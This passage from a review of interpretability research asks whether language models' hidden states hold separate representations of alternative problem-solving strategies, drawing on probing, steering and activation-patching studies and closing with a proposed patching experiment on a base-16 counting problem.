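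The study's more basic limitation for explaining disagreement is that each model wrote only one greedy solution per problem, so the clusters compare solutions to different problems. A model that always solved a given problem the same way could still produce them. The clusters suggest that similar methods involve similar patterns of activity, but not that one problem has several representations.

### Hundreds of attempts at one puzzle

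For that, researchers need repeated attempts at the same problem. Fang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Probing-Guided Search for Diverse Solution Exploration of LLMs*, sampled 512 responses from Qwen3-8B on each of 204 Game of 24 puzzles. The player must combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. With 2, 6, 9 and 11, two solutions are

$$11 + 9 + 6 - 2 = 24 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 6 \times (11 - 9 + 2) = 24.$$

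Each puzzle had at least four kinds of solution. Expressions with the same logic, such as $7 \times 5 - 10 - 1$ and $7 \times 5 - (10 + 1)$, counted as one kind.

The researchers then tested whether pairs of responses with the same kind of solution were more similar than other pairs. They compared embeddings of the text with hidden states from the model's 32nd layer, using either the whole response or only the final answer. The scores, where guessing gives 0.5, were:

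| | Text embedding | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Whole response | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Final answer only | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Hidden states separated the solutions no better than text embeddings did when both covered the same part of the response. Fang and colleagues emphasize that hidden states of the answer do much better than embeddings of the whole response, but almost all of that improvement comes from looking at the answer rather than the whole response.

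In this game the final answer is the whole expression, so it contains the solution. The answer to the base-16 problem is only a number, 19 or 20, so hidden states averaged over it would mostly reproduce a grouping by answer. The categories also describe where a search ended rather than how the model searched. A model may try combinations in the same way in two samples and happen to find a different solution first in each.

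Hidden states were more useful when the researchers cut a response off partway through and made the model answer immediately. A search that favoured partial solutions whose forced answers had dissimilar hidden states found more varied program tests and chemical products than a search that compared the text of those answers. Hidden states may therefore contain details that the wording of an answer lacks, although the experiment does not identify those details.

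### Reading the strategy early

Altabaa and Lafferty (2026), in *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models*, looked for the strategy directly. They trained a model on six kinds of simple task, each with three strategies that a program could recognize. To write 45 in base 4, for instance, the model could divide repeatedly by 4 and collect the remainders, or break the number into powers of 4:

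$$45 = 2 \cdot 16 + 3 \cdot 4 + 1.$$

Probes could identify the strategy from the hidden states on all the tasks, but they did so best at the points where the model was already carrying it out in the text. A reader can also identify the strategy once a trace contains "45/4 = 11, remainder 1". The result shows that the hidden states track the strategy in use, but it is much weaker evidence that the model had chosen that strategy beforehand.

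Other studies predict different things from early states. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) examined whether a model had encoded a decision to use a tool before its reasoning began, and how the reasoning changed when that signal was disturbed. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) used activations from partial traces to predict the likelihood of various later behaviours. Its probes did much better than always guessing the average. They also relied on different features from probes that detect behaviour the model has already shown, so a probe trained on traces where the strategy is obvious may be poorly suited to detecting it early.

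Predictions from hidden states should be compared with predictions from the problem's text. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) predicted, before a model wrote anything, whether it would solve a problem. On MATH problems, a probe of one small model's hidden states scored 0.838, and a classifier based on the problem's words scored 0.771. Much of the signal was therefore in the problem's wording.

Even that comparison can overstate the advantage of hidden states, because word counts miss much of what a text says. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) predicted correctness from the first 48 tokens of a model's reasoning. Hidden states scored about 0.76 and a word-count classifier 0.64, but a language model fine-tuned to read the text predicted about as well as the hidden states when comparing different questions. The hidden states did carry a signal when comparing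 two answers to the same question, which is the comparison that matters for disagreement. Both studies predicted success rather than strategy. A similar study of strategies would have to use repeated attempts at one problem, with a strong text classifier as the baseline.

### States that a probe can read but the model may not use

Even a perfect probe doesn't test the third premise. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) gives an example from addition. In 27 + 15, the units add to 12, so the model has to carry 1 into the tens column. Probes could read such carries from the hidden states of a 7-billion-parameter model. If the model uses this information, changing the carry from 1 to 0 should change the answer from 42 to 32.

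Dalton tried to make changes like this in longer sums, choosing cases where only one digit of the answer should change. Steering along the direction the probe had found did not work. One patching method, which learns what part of a state to swap, produced the predicted answer in 1.6% of 64 cases for an early version of the model and 12.5% for the final version. Another, which replaced the states at eight tokens just before the calculation, never produced it. The carries may be spread over several places, or the model may not use them the way the standard method does. The edits may also have been in the wrong place.

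In this task, the model's written reasoning affected its answers, but changing the information a probe could read from its states had no reliable effect. Dalton gave three versions of the model one another's traces, and all three answered more accurately with the final version's. The final version's predictions also depended more on sentences about carries than on randomly chosen sentences.

In other cases, changing the states has clear effects. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, compressed the hidden states of GPT-OSS-20B during mathematical reasoning into summaries of 128 numbers and clustered the summaries. A language model named each cluster based on typical passages of text. When asked to add the numbers from 1 to 11, GPT-OSS-20B normally added them one at a time. When the researchers briefly steered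 it towards a cluster named "known formula retrieval" at the start of its response, it used $n(n+1)/2$ instead.

This is direct evidence that a hidden state can change the strategy. However, both methods give 66, so the strategy made no difference to the answer in this example. Steering also could not stop the model from using the formula for the numbers from 1 to 61, which suggests that steering selects among strategies a model was already likely to use.

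Steering can also change how a model interprets a question. Steering towards a cluster about ambiguous phrasing led the model to treat an amount of money with no stated currency as Indian rupees. The same kind of steering produced signs of resolving ambiguity on 30 of 33 other prompts. It might also change how a model interprets the bagel puzzle, where the answer is 0 or 2 depending on the direction of the cut.

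*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested two ways of intervening after a model had proposed an answer. One was to rewrite the proposal to sound more or less confident, and the other was to steer the hidden state of the proposal's last token. Steering controlled more reliably whether the model committed to the answer. This shows that hidden states can affect what follows in ways that the wording does not make obvious, even though two traces with the same words always have the same states.

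### One representation or several

Just before the model chooses between counting and converting, its hidden states may already contain a separate representation for each strategy, perhaps a partial count of binary digits and a rough decimal value. Or they may contain a single representation of the number and the question, from which the model can continue with either strategy. In that case, a decimal value appears only after the model has begun to write a conversion.

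Sampling more traces cannot distinguish between these, because the mixture model of strategy and execution will fit the output either way. Altabaa and Lafferty point out that many different mixtures produce the same or nearly the same distribution of responses. In the extreme case, every "strategy" in the mixture has the same distribution as the original model, so the mixture matches the model's distribution of responses exactly even though the choice of strategy has no effect. Altabaa and Lafferty did train an adapted model with an explicit variable that corresponded to recognizable strategies, but that variable came from the extra training, so it does not show that the original model had one.

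Some evidence suggests that a model forms several representations of a problem. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), models had to find a path through a network with two correct paths and one decoy, none of which shared any points. Before a model wrote its path, its hidden states carried more information about the correct path it did not take than about the decoy. The ratio between the two was larger for a model trained to predict several tokens at once than for one trained to predict only the next token. But a model with a single representation of the network's connections could also show this pattern, since those connections distinguish a correct path from a decoy.

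Sion (2026) points out in *Before the Choice* that finding information about an alternative in a hidden state does not show that the model worked the alternative out, or that the information influenced its choice. If a probe can detect which option the model chose, and only one other option qualifies, it can also identify the unchosen option by elimination, without detecting any information about it.

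To prevent this, Sion built pairs of small symbolic worlds. In both worlds of a pair, the model chose path A over paths B and C. In one world only B continued, and in the other only C did. The representations of B and C that might have revealed the answer were identical in the two worlds. A probe's predictions of which path continued were right 52.1% of the time, which is consistent with guessing. An earlier probe had also failed, scoring 0.020 against 0.195 for a baseline that used only the text and the model's choice. Sion concludes only that these probes did not find such representations, not that the models lacked them.

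The rest of the evidence fits a single representation somewhat better, at least on problems that take many steps. Early hidden states reveal little about the final answer on such problems, and probes detect a strategy mainly where the text expresses it. When Fang and colleagues plotted average hidden states for each kind of solution, the paths began close together and gradually separated. One starting point with several continuations would produce this pattern, although averaging could hide alternatives present from the start. Problems with two readings may be different. A model could represent both ways of cutting the bagel in its hidden states and still have a single representation of the base-16 number.

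### An intervention that would separate them

In *Grounding latent algorithm routing in transformer reasoning*, Zhang and Ma (2026) propose three requirements for concluding that a model has an internal variable for its method. The variable should change when the situation calls for a different method, it should stay the same when only the wording changes, and editing it should switch the method without making the answers much worse. They trained small models on prediction tasks where the best statistical method depended on the data, and found internal directions that met these requirements in the larger ones.

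A variable like that could still do no more than select a strategy. Editing it might make the model more likely to write "convert to decimal" without changing any representation of the number. To tell the two accounts apart, an experiment has to change what the model represents about the problem and then check whether the change affects every strategy.

The base-16 problem would suit this. The number 16666 differs from 66666 only in its first digit, and it has 17 binary digits instead of 19. Counting gives 20 − 3, because the leading 1 is 0001 in binary. Converting gives 91,750, which lies between $2^{16}$ and $2^{17}$. Researchers could proceed as follows:

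1. Find a point from which the model sometimes counts and sometimes converts.
2. Run the model on the same text with 16666 in place of 66666, and save its hidden states.
3. Patch parts of those states into the original run, and sample many continuations.
4. Sort the continuations by strategy, using a judge that cannot see the answers, and compare how often each strategy now gives 17.

Patching every state would change the question, so both strategies would give 17 on either account. Partial patches could tell the two accounts apart. The researchers could also make a second edit to steer the model away from counting, then write the first few words of a count and let the model finish.

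| Edit | If there is one representation | If there are several |
|---|---|---|
| Patch part of the representation of the first digit | Counting and converting change to 17 together | One patch changes counting alone, and another changes converting alone |
| Steer away from counting, then start a count for the model | It counts as accurately as before | It counts less accurately, while converting is unaffected |

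The digit has to be one that both strategies need. If researchers changed something that only counting used, only counting would change, even if both strategies shared a single representation. The patches also have to cover the question's tokens, because the model can attend to them while it reasons. They have to cover a range of layers too, because the two strategies might use the same representation at different depths.

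Patching has already worked on a simpler choice. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) asked Gemma-3-27B to choose between two tasks, A and B. The researchers copied the hidden state at the end of a prompt that listed B first into a run that listed A first. This reversed the model's choice in most cases, but only within a narrow range of layers. An experiment on strategies could miss the right layers just as easily, so it would first need to show that some patch can make the model answer 17 under both strategies. Otherwise, a failure to change the two strategies' answers separately would mean nothing.
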